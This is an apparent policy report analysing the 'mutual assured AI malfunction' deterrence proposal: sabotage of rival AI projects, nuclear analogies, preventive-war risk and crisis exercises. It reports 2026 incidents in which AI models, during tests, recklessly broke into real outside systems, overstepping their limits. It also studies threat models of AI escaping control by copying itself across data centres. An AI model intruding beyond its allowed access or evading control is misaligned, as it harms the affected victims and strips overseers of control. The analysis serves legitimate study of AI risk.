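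Abecassis expects weak denial to push states towards deterrence by punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war. But he allows that the threat of denial could still work, because governments are often cautious and a high chance of losing a huge investment could put them off even when the likely gains seem to justify the risk.

Better defences could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect well-funded AI projects to improve their security, perhaps by using large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their software. A state that shut out hackers and infiltrators could unintentionally leave its rivals with missile strikes as their only means of sabotage.

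### What delay can still achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can set up a more stable system with better verification. They compare it to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which also aim to stop a project before it succeeds.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction think the threat of sabotage can help even before anyone acts on it. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. Small attacks can also serve as warnings, and a state that ignores them and continues behind stronger defenses reveals its intentions.

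The argument that defending against sabotage slows a project down is fairly convincing, since bunkers take years to build and security measures slow researchers. The value of the delay depends on who is delayed and how they use the time. If only the leader loses six months, others can catch up. If the United States and China slow each other down equally, as in the tabletop exercises, the gap between them stays about the same, but both have more time to negotiate or work on safety.

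Delay would matter most during an intelligence recursion. If AI research were moving at ten times today's speed, a three-month stoppage would hold back what would now take two and a half years. The project could make up that progress within three months of restarting, but the delay might give other governments enough time to agree on a response. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument if a rival can find the right data centre and attack it in time.

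### Stopping an AI that nobody controls

Sabotage that cancels a training run, or deters a government from starting one, removes the danger from that run for as long as the project stays stopped, because an AI that does not yet exist cannot escape. The saboteur doesn't need to know whether the developers' safeguards would have worked.

Sabotage can still help if an AI has escaped its developers' control but remains inside one data centre. The developers could turn it off faster than a foreign government could, so sabotage would matter mainly if they had not noticed the problem or refused to act. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches that several states could use together. A government that feared its own AI might welcome such a switch, but it would have to treat an uninvited attack as hostile.

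Once the AI has copied itself elsewhere, destroying the original data centre would not be enough to stop it. Like a developer with backups, it could survive the loss, just as Amazon's customers recovered because their data was stored in more than one place. To remove it, governments would have to find every copy, including any in their own countries, and might have to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. The largest attacks on the escalation ladder would destroy much of the world's computing capacity and could still miss a copy.

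Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to deter projects that risk losing control of a recursion, and leave the danger of AI agents let loose on the world to nonproliferation. A project that has lost control cannot go back to a safer version, so an attack has to come while the AI is still in a known place, and perhaps before anyone can prove that it is dangerous.

### How sabotage could make a project less safe

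Sabotage meant to make a model perform badly may also damage its safeguards. Developers use training to make a model honest and willing to accept correction, as well as to teach it skills. An outside saboteur cannot test the result of tampering as thoroughly as the developers can. The attack might leave the model just as capable but harder to control. This point and the next two are inferences, not based on any known case of a state sabotaging frontier AI.

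The risk would be greater in a recursion, where control of later generations depends on control of the first. A flaw that a saboteur hid in the first generation could affect all the work those AIs did, including monitoring their successors.

Two of the paper's recommendations also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest cutting a dangerous AI's data centre off from outside networks to keep the AI from escaping. They also want rivals to be able to disrupt the project with cyberattacks, to keep the standoff stable. But isolating the data centre would keep out most hackers too, and any secret connection left for them might let the AI escape. Disloyal employees could still sabotage an isolated project from inside, and rivals could attack its power supply, but the best-contained project would be one of the hardest to sabotage quietly.

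Fear of an attack could make developers hurry and cut safety work. A government that expects missiles in six months, for example, has a reason to finish its AI system in five. After an attack, developers with fewer chips would also be tempted to cut safety work.

Whether sabotage reduces the overall danger depends on how often it stops a project for good. As an invented example, suppose a project has a 20% chance of losing control, and sabotage stops it permanently 40% of the time and leaves it to continue in more of a hurry the other 60%. Sabotage then lowers the total risk as long as the hurried project's risk stays below about 33%, because 60% of 33% is about 20%. If sabotage only ever delays a project, any increase above 20% makes things worse. So if Abecassis is right about delay, sabotage makes people safer only if someone uses the extra time well.

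Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think extra time could help improve safety techniques and let society prepare better. They also see a danger in a long standoff, because states that want AI able to prevail against a powerful adversary might encourage that AI to seek power. They can't determine how much deterrence would add to this risk, or whether its overall effect would be good or bad, because states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

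### Open to superpowers but closed to terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might release them out of conviction, but not to aim for security that would keep out the most capable governments. Such security could take years of extreme effort, and companies would have to remove researchers who are Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would drive talent abroad, fail to stop the spying and make escalation more likely. Delaney accordingly lists staying below the top level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour.

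In principle, a company can be secure against most terrorists but still vulnerable to a major intelligence agency. Such an agency can recruit employees, spend years on a single target and use software flaws that nobody else has found, while few terrorists can do any of this.

The gap between security that stops rogue actors and security that stops superpowers is less dependable than the policy needs it to be. The paper counts small pariah states among the "rogue actors" who must not get dangerous AI, and it also describes North Korea stealing billions through hacking. A company whose security lets in Chinese or American spies may also let in North Korean ones. Hacking tools also spread. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world in 2017, used one that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could let rogue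 groups carry out attacks like Stuxnet, which until now only states and highly skilled operatives could manage. As that happens, stopping terrorists will require security closer to the level needed to stop a superpower.

A state could resolve some of this by guarding its model weights as closely as possible while leaving the data centre exposed to physical attack, or letting rivals keep the means to cut off its power. Terrorists would then find the model hard to steal, but a superpower could still shut down the data centre. This combination is this report's own suggestion. Its serious drawback is that strong protection for the weights would also block much of the spying and covert sabotage at the bottom of the escalation ladder, so a worried rival would have to begin with something more destructive.

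If companies leave the weights within a superpower's reach and it steals them, the superpower has to guard the model too, and terrorists can target whichever owner has weaker security. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. A real backdoor would be another flaw that someone else could discover.

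They consider public release a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, because a published model stays available to everyone. But a state that stole a leading model might be tempted to publish it. That would end the leader's exclusive hold on the model, although the leader might still have more chips to run it on. It would also give the model to people who could not be deterred by threats to a data centre. Each of these people could run it without its developers' safeguards, even if it was already difficult to control.

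## Whether mutual threats of sabotage would be stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to keep the peace as well as slow AI development. That works only if neither side gains by attacking early and if false alarms or minor acts of sabotage do not escalate into war. Nuclear deterrence has met these conditions for about 80 years. Much of the criticism therefore starts from how closely deterrence by AI sabotage resembles it.

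### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney check whether a standoff over AI would have the seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work. They find four missing and three doubtful.

| Nuclear deterrence | A standoff over AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | Progress comes in steps, with no clear point at which to respond | Missing |
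| The victim sees the attack coming | A state may hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge its danger | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI could imitate another country's code and communications, or attack with no clear operator | Missing |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether attacks using AI could break a state's defences | Doubtful |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers may rebuild or move elsewhere | Doubtful |
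| Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | An AI may escape human control | Doubtful |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Missing |

The row on attribution is weaker than it looks because it concerns attacks that use AI. Under MAIM, an AI project triggers the sabotage, and everyone knows which country a data centre is in. Attribution matters more to the victim of sabotage, who has to decide whom to blame.

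Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison sets the wrong standard for MAIM, because a state under MAIM acts before its rival's project succeeds and so doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether anyone can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state from pursuing a project either way. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived with some of its assumptions under strain. The 2025 paper contributed to the confusion by using the phrase "retaliatory response" in its conclusion.

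This means the row on surviving weapons no longer applies, and most of the row on attribution doesn't either. A state that plans to act first still has to recognise the danger in time and have a working means of sabotage, and its rival still has to understand the threat.

Acting first also creates a problem that retaliation avoids. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when neither side could get away with a first strike. MAIM relies on a standing threat of first strikes to keep order.

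A government with safe missile submarines can wait for proof that an attack is real, because it can still retaliate afterwards. But if it waits for the same certainty about a rival's AI project, it may lose its only chance to stop the project.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that an attack on a rival's project always works and costs the attacker 30, whether it comes now or later. If the project is dangerous and the state misses its chance, it loses 100. Let r be the chance that the project is dangerous and m the chance that, by the time the evidence is clear, it is too late to act. Attacking now costs 30. Waiting costs nothing if the project is harmless. If it is dangerous, waiting costs 100 when the chance has gone and 30 when it hasn't, an average of 30 + 70m. The state does better to attack at once if

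r × (30 + 70m) > 30

| Chance that waiting is fatal (m) | How sure the state must be before it attacks (r) |
|---|---|
| 0% | It always pays to wait |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Nuclear submarines keep a state near the top row. A fast intelligence recursion would push it towards the bottom row, where it would attack projects it believes are probably harmless.

### The RAND commentary

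Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned of this in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary published in March 2025, the same month as the paper. They expected each side to be close to paranoid about the other, with poor intelligence and no obvious threshold for attack. Mazarr later quoted their phrase for the likely result, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

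They also doubted that either country could carry out the threat, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and a state that reached superintelligence before the attack arrived might be able to block it. Crippling a whole industry might take hundreds of strikes, while stopping one recursion in a few data centres would take far fewer. But a rival that could not tell which of a dozen American laboratories was running the recursion might have to hit many of them.

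The objection that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged is roughly right for a quietly spoiled training run. It is less true of a missile strike, because a state that gives up a bid for superintelligence keeps its chips and can still use them to sell ordinary AI services. A state that halts under a mutual agreement also gets its rival's restraint in return, while the victim of an attack gets nothing.

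The objection that sabotage gains the attacker too little is weaker when the attacker has fallen behind. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might gladly give up its own AI project to destroy its opponent's more valuable one, so a threat to sabotage its AI in return would not restrain it much. Such threats deter only states with valuable AI projects of their own.

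Rehman and his colleagues also object that such threats are coercive, which affects stability as well as the question of who is the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians to portray negotiation under threat as weakness and surrender to blackmail, which could prevent a settlement that would benefit both countries. A government must also believe that giving way will protect it. If it opens its data centres and leaves them exposed, its rival could still attack or make another demand.

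### Whether the saboteur would dare

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, left room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could therefore risk nuclear war by disabling an American AI project with a cyberattack, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of an American superintelligence.

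Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by citing much the same American threat as proof that a warning can deter without a precise red line. But a threat that keeps foreign hackers away from the power grid should also discourage them from disabling a data centre's power plant, which is a step on the paper's escalation ladder. Threats of sabotage therefore become less credible as vague threats of retaliation become more effective.

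This is less of a problem for quiet attacks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure in advance where the threshold lies. A state that expects to stay hidden is also hard to deter with threats of punishment. But the attacks that are easiest to hide tend to do less damage, so the most believable threats of sabotage are also the ones a determined rival could most easily tolerate.

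Mueller mentions that a state can make retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack on them seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to build data centres far from cities for the opposite reason, so that an attack seems less likely to escalate. A government could therefore weaken its rival's threat of sabotage by building its data centres near cities.

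The racing state may also think that its rival is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, and Mueller says that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out threats over the past decade. Delaney answers that a state can show it is serious by escalating one step at a time. This would make the threat more convincing, but it would require several real attacks on a nuclear power.

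Another obstacle is that governments regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this will change in time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Since then, some American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how the United States might halt a Chinese AGI project. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the idea of strikes as reckless and widely criticised. An exercise is far from a decision to attack, and the CNAS report expresses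 doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance. But the recommendation supports Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that security experts would come to consider preventive sabotage.

It is less clear that China's leaders think this way. According to CNAS, AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is less of a guiding goal for Chinese AI developers than for those in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. That strategy would depend on espionage, and if China destroyed the American project, it would lose what it hoped to copy.

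### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The stability of these threats depends on how bad it would be to lose the race to superintelligence. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence would probably not free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a rival, the state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without any chance to rehearse them.

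The rival could also respond without superintelligence of its own. It could deploy decoys and cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could each keep missile submarines in a large lake. A perfect missile shield would give a rival a reason to deliver bombs in other ways, such as by smuggling them into the enemy's cities. Fearon finds it hard to see how an AI could prevent all of these responses unless it was capable of mind control.

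He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much a state cares about the outcome of such a crisis matters at least as much as its military strength. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up.

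Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify a frantic arms race or a preemptive attack. If both governments believed him, neither would see much reason for sabotage. But his auction also implies that a threat of sabotage is more credible than Wildeford and Delaney allow. A state that expects to be at its rival's mercy has its survival at stake, while the racing state could drop its project and remain a great power. The threatened state may therefore be willing to take a greater risk than the racing state.

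In the worst case, the two governments disagree. One might attack because it believes that AI is about to defeat its nuclear forces, while the other, sharing Fearon's view, sees an unprovoked assault on its industry. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. States that feel less sure of their nuclear forces may also build more of them.

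He writes that he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself. Missile submarines would not deter an AI that nobody controls, so his argument weakens the fear of dominance but not the fear of losing control.

### Who might start a preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position if it fights later. Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that push states towards such wars, and apply them to AGI, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a version of the work titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they analyse three scenarios and judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to keep an AGI monopoly it already has than to prevent a monopoly.

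That finding is a problem for MAIM, which is mostly about lagging states attacking the leader. A leader with AGI might sabotage everyone else's projects and call this self-defence too. It would probably have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation. A threat of sabotage can then protect the monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues want it to prevent.

Threats of sabotage also could not deter a state with no serious AI projects, because it would have little AI to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading states' projects or stealing their models.

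RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026) uses game theory to model how the United States and China choose between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in the simplest version of the model each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the incentives more competitive. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will seldom need to carry out their threats of sabotage, but in this model the states do sabotage each other. This result depends partly on the choice of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so an offer to stop in exchange for restraint has no effect in a single round.

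### Whether the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would carry. They argue that rational states that do not cooperate would escalate anyway, each improvising its own threats and guessing at the other's limits. Agreed escalation ladders, inspections and regular talks about red lines would, in their view, make the impulse to escalate less dangerous.

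This answers part of the RAND commentary well, because inspections would reduce the risk of a premature attack. In the calculation above, a state that trusts inspectors to warn it in time has a lower m, so it can wait for stronger evidence. Talks would also help a government distinguish a limited act of sabotage from the start of a war.

An agreed escalation ladder does little to make threats of sabotage more credible. A state that hesitates to attack a nuclear power's data centres would still have the same reason to hesitate, and the ladder may even make retaliation easier to plan. The two governments also have to agree on the ladder before it can calm them, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect the more minimal forms of MAIM to work without a treaty.

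Whether MAIM is stabilizing also depends on the alternative. It compares well with an unregulated race in which both sides prepare to sabotage each other and share no information. But MAIM requires states to remain vulnerable to attack, and a project that can survive an attack gives its owner less reason to panic and its rival less reason to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems more resilient. Even if the race is to blame for the instability, it doesn't follow that vulnerability is safer than resilience.

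In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would reserve the threat of force by a coalition of states for extreme cases, in which a country has broken well-defined safety and security standards. A preemptive strike, by contrast, happens partly because no such standards exist. In his view, the same attack is less destabilising when it enforces a rule that its target knew about, so it matters whether the rules or the threats come first. Hendrycks and Khoja would have the threats come first and help bring about the rules.

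### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney's forecast combines a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. The three figures divide the future into four outcomes:

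| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| It does, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| Attacks cause the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

By Delaney's own definitions, the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months is 42%, the sum of the last two rows. He gives it as 25%, but that is the chance that the United States also gives way.

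The 17% chance that China does serious damage to American AI and the United States refuses to yield matters more for stability, and it is high for a system meant to keep the peace. In some of these cases the Americans would quietly rebuild behind better defences, but these cases also include most of the ways a large war could start.

The 25% leaves out cases where the United States never starts a dangerous project because it fears sabotage, since no attack then takes place and Delaney's second condition is false. He recognises that a government expecting to back down might decide not to race visibly at all, but his three numbers cover only deterrence that succeeds after an attack. They may therefore understate the chance that threats alone are enough.

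He multiplies the figures after "taking these three premises as largely independent". Multiplying does not require independence if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, so that 60% is the chance of an attack in the cases where China expects disempowerment. But someone who estimates each step separately may miss what the steps have in common. Leaders who are convinced that AI will decide the future are more likely to fear disempowerment, to attack hard and to persuade the other side that they mean it.

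Suppose the three chances are 90%, 80% and 80% if governments take superintelligence very seriously, and 50%, 40% and 40% if they do not. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are still 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance of all three is 33%. That chance could be lower if one of the three made another less likely. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

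People who replied to his review disagreed about the inputs. One gave 90% for Chinese fear, 95% for the milder kinds of sabotage and 70% for American restraint. That made about 60% overall, but only about 20% for direct strikes. This reader thought low-level sabotage could work as an outlet, since a hawkish government could respond in kind instead of starting a war. They expected the standoff to last a few years, until either training became cheap enough to hide, or defences became too good for hackers and China proved unwilling to go further. Another reader doubted that elderly party leaders would ever be confident enough in such an outlandish threat to risk war over it.

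Disagreement is so wide that the 25% is most useful for showing which question to ask. If the first reader is right, mild sabotage is likely and serious attacks are unlikely. The standoff would then be fairly calm while it lasted, but would probably not stop anyone.

### What people do in simulated crises

No two governments are known to have been in this position, so researchers have studied it through role-playing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The game's developers reported that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also reported that companies often stress safety to governments but neglect it internally, which would give a suspicious rival another reason to worry.

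RAND has run a series of crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had to act, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed it would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and this would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

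This raises a concern about the waiting problem, because the officials most convinced that time is short are also the ones who would skip meetings where a colleague might question the evidence. The exercises cannot show how often real leaders would attack, since the players risk nothing, but they suggest which beliefs make people more willing to use force.

### When an AI causes the incident

In another RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants played the president's most senior security advisers, meeting during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible, because other countries' responses would depend on it.

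Milder versions of such an incident happened in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

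These models had not escaped for good, and the companies could still shut them down. But nobody had ordered the intrusions, and a victim could not have known that from the outside. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, its investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers and mistaken it for a deliberate attack.

MAIM makes that mistake more likely because it leads governments to expect this kind of intrusion. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need attribution, but their argument applies to a state deciding whether to start a project. A state that has just found an intruder in its data centre needs to know whether anyone sent the intruder, and who, before it can respond sensibly.

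Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a related danger, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. A terrorist group or a smaller state might try this by staging an act of sabotage, and AI that can imitate another country's hackers would make the deception easier. The incidents of 2026 suggest that software could also provoke such a conflict by accident.

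Accidents of this kind would interfere with MAIM even if they never caused a war. Hendrycks and Khoja want a state to be able to use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. If AI agents regularly break into systems by mistake, the rival may take the warning for another accident. A state caught in deliberate sabotage could also blame its software, and the victim would find this hard to disprove.

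An AI that had fully escaped its developers would cause a deeper problem, because a threat works only if its target can comply. If the United States had already lost control of a project, it could not stop the project even if China threatened to attack. The AI itself might not respond to threats as a state does. A commenter on Delaney's review argued that a government has to protect its population, while a misaligned AI could accept the loss of a data centre to a nuclear strike if it expected to win in the end. Such an AI might therefore act with a much smaller advantage than any government would need.

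The incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed to open by September 2026 could help with the simpler cases. A company that discovered its model in a Chinese network could tell its government, which could call Beijing before anyone retaliated. The company would first have to notice the intrusion, and Beijing would have to believe the call, even though a government that had ordered the sabotage would have good reason to make the same one.

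## How much of the proposal rests on fear of uncontrolled AI

A government that phones its rival about an escaped model is treating loss of control as a danger to both countries. MAIM may not depend on this shared fear, because a state that fears only conquest already has a reason to sabotage its rival's AI projects. The fear that motivates a state affects which projects it would attack and when it would stop making threats.

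### Three routes to lost control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. A summary table near the end of their paper pairs each with a different part of the strategy.

| Route | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of control | Companies and armies hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back | Competitiveness |
| Unleashed agents | Someone releases an AI that copies itself and gathers resources | Nonproliferation |
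| Intelligence recursion | AIs design their successors faster than people can check the work | Deterrence |

By this count, deterrence deals with one of the three routes to losing control of AI. This is partly for practical reasons, since sabotage abroad cannot stop the erosion of human control at home, and a terrorist who wants to release an AI agent may have no data centre to threaten. But the routes are not equally dangerous. "Superintelligence Strategy" presents loss of control as the default outcome of a fast recursion, which is also the most direct route to superintelligence.

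The other two remedies fit their problems loosely. Competitiveness is an odd way to prevent erosion, since it includes a call for armed forces to adopt more AI. Its most relevant part is a legal framework for AI agents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, summarises the framework as a duty of reasonable care towards the public, another towards the person the agent works for, and a duty not to lie. A company could follow all these rules and still replace every manager who understood the business. Even good rules for each delegated decision would not remove the competitive pressure to delegate.

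Nonproliferation keeps chips and model weights away from people who might release a dangerous agent. It does much less about an agent that gets out of a well-guarded laboratory by accident, as Claude models did on a small scale during Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026. Mowshowitz finds little in the legal proposals for dealing with an agent that is already loose, beyond encouraging other AIs not to do business with it.

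Hendrycks and his co-authors did not sort the dangers rigidly. Their summary table assigns recursion to deterrence, but an appendix puts ways of measuring it in the category of rogue actors.

### What the authors told different readers

In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as the response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and do not mention loss of control. But in the executive summary, they name two ways a race could endanger other states, listing loss of control first and a superintelligence that its makers do control second. In the conclusion, they return to states that seek a monopoly on power.

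Hendrycks also announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. He reprinted the executive summary and added comments for the forum's members, including one on superweapons as a reason for states to compete. Those members had worried about uncontrolled AI for years and needed little persuading that an AI might escape, so he may have concentrated on what they were more likely to doubt.

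Two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks explained it on a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He described a recursion much like the one in the paper. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he called the three most cited AI researchers, all think that people might lose control of such a process. He said other states "wouldn't like the sound of that". He added only afterwards that a superintelligence under its owner's control would also threaten those states' survival.

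His answer was different when he discussed which capabilities would provoke sabotage. He thought some cyber capabilities might, but expert-level virology would not, because superpowers have a common interest in keeping it from terrorists. His clearest examples were the threats to nuclear deterrence described in the paper, such as AI that finds submarines, and all of them require an AI that does what its owner wants.

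In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja began their defence of MAIM with superweapons and the impossibility of trusting a rival that has them. They then presented a recursion as the most plausible path to dominance, and only after that as a way to lose control of AI. They used the danger of losing control to explain why even a country's allies would object to its running a recursion. An ally has less reason than an enemy to fear conquest, but an escaped AI would threaten both equally.

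The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the research centre's advocacy arm, went further in this direction. Its statement on the paper is about the balance of power and American leadership. The statement defines MAIM by the pursuit of dominance and mentions controlling AI only as one of the challenges the paper describes.

The order in which people list their reasons is weak evidence of what moves them, particularly when they are addressing officials. Hendrycks told Lawfare that he had discussed the paper in Washington the week before, including in the building that houses much of the White House staff. An official whose job is to watch China will respond more readily to a Chinese superweapon than to a theory about machine goals. Still, these texts fairly consistently cite dominance to explain why a state would make threats, and loss of control to explain why a race would be bad for everyone,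 including the winner.

### Removing one fear at a time

Removing one danger at a time and seeing how much of the proposal still makes sense is a better test than counting mentions. The table gives the likely effect on each part of the proposal in two hypothetical cases. In the first, every developer can keep any AI under control, however capable it becomes. In the second, control remains uncertain but no lead in AI could ever overcome nuclear deterrence, which is close to what Fearon believes.

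| Part of the design | If control were certain | If dominance were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Threats against the leading rival | Stay | Stay only if its project looks unsafe |
| Threats against an ally, or a state far behind | Mostly go | Stay if the project looks unsafe |
| Red line at fully automated research | Becomes a rough warning that a lead may grow | Stays |
| Data centres away from cities | Stay | Stay |
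| Security that a superpower can get past | Stays | Loses much of its appeal |
| Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists | Stays | Stays |
| A slow, joint recursion at the end | Joint, but with no need to be slow | Slow, with less need to share power |

If AI were certain to stay under human control, most of the system of deterrence by sabotage would remain. China would still fear an American superintelligence, prepare attacks on American data centres and want them to stay vulnerable. But the threat would be cruder, because a state would consider only its rival's lead and not how well people were supervising the research.

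If states were sure they could control AI, their promises to each other might also be easier to believe. Delaney suggests that the United States could give its AI a rule that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would trust this only if it believed that training reliably produces an AI that follows its rules. But such an AI would have to block some of its own government's orders, so the United States would have to give up some control to reassure China. Delaney doubts that it would accept so strict a limit.

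If dominance were impossible, the case for sabotage would shrink much more. States would lose their main military reason to race, although companies would still want the profits. Both governments would then have similar interests, since neither could win and either could cause a disaster. They could share safety research without worrying that it would help the other side win a war. A state might still need the threat of sabotage to stop a foreign project whose leaders denied the danger.

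Without a fear of dominance, the policy of leaving model weights within reach of a superpower's spies would make much less sense. Rivals would not need to steal weights to close the gap between them, and a second copy would be another chance for someone to lose control.

The threat of sabotage therefore depends mainly on the fear that a rival will gain dominance, while the choice of red line and the insistence on a slow finish depend more on the fear of losing control of AI. The test is limited because the two dangers are linked. States racing for dominance have less time for safety, so an accident would also be less likely if AI no longer offered dominance.

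### How the standoff is meant to end

MAIM leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a period in which AI makes countries richer, leaders see more to gain from trade, and relations between the great powers improve. They think the powers could then begin a slow, joint recursion. Hendrycks similarly said on Lawfare that states would block a bid for superintelligence unless it took place "under more agreeable conditions", such as clear sharing of the benefits, which he thought would come much later.

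The slow pace makes sense only if the powers fear losing control. Two governments that worried only about dominance could agree on how to divide the benefits and then build superintelligence as fast as they liked.

The plan gives little detail on how the powers would choose a pace or measure the risk. If they applied Compton's limit of three in a million to a whole recursion of ten AI generations, each generation could have a risk of only about three in ten million. No known test can measure an AI system's risk nearly that precisely. A joint project would therefore have to accept a much higher risk or wait for a science of AI safety that does not exist.

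Sabotage would also lose most of its purpose at this stage. While the powers shared one project, neither would be racing against a separate rival, although each could still threaten a partner that left to start its own. Once the joint project had produced a superintelligence, a missile strike on its data centre might come too late. People would then have to rely on being able to control the AI, and MAIM can only give them more time to learn how.

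### Alignment as a problem with no final solution

Hendrycks and colleagues regard controlling a recursion as a "wicked problem", a term from social planning for a problem that keeps changing as people work on it and never has a final solution. They contrast it with "tame" problems that engineers can solve, such as getting today's AIs to follow instructions. They expect that people will have to manage the danger continually, adjusting safeguards such as lie detectors and isolated data centres as the AIs change.

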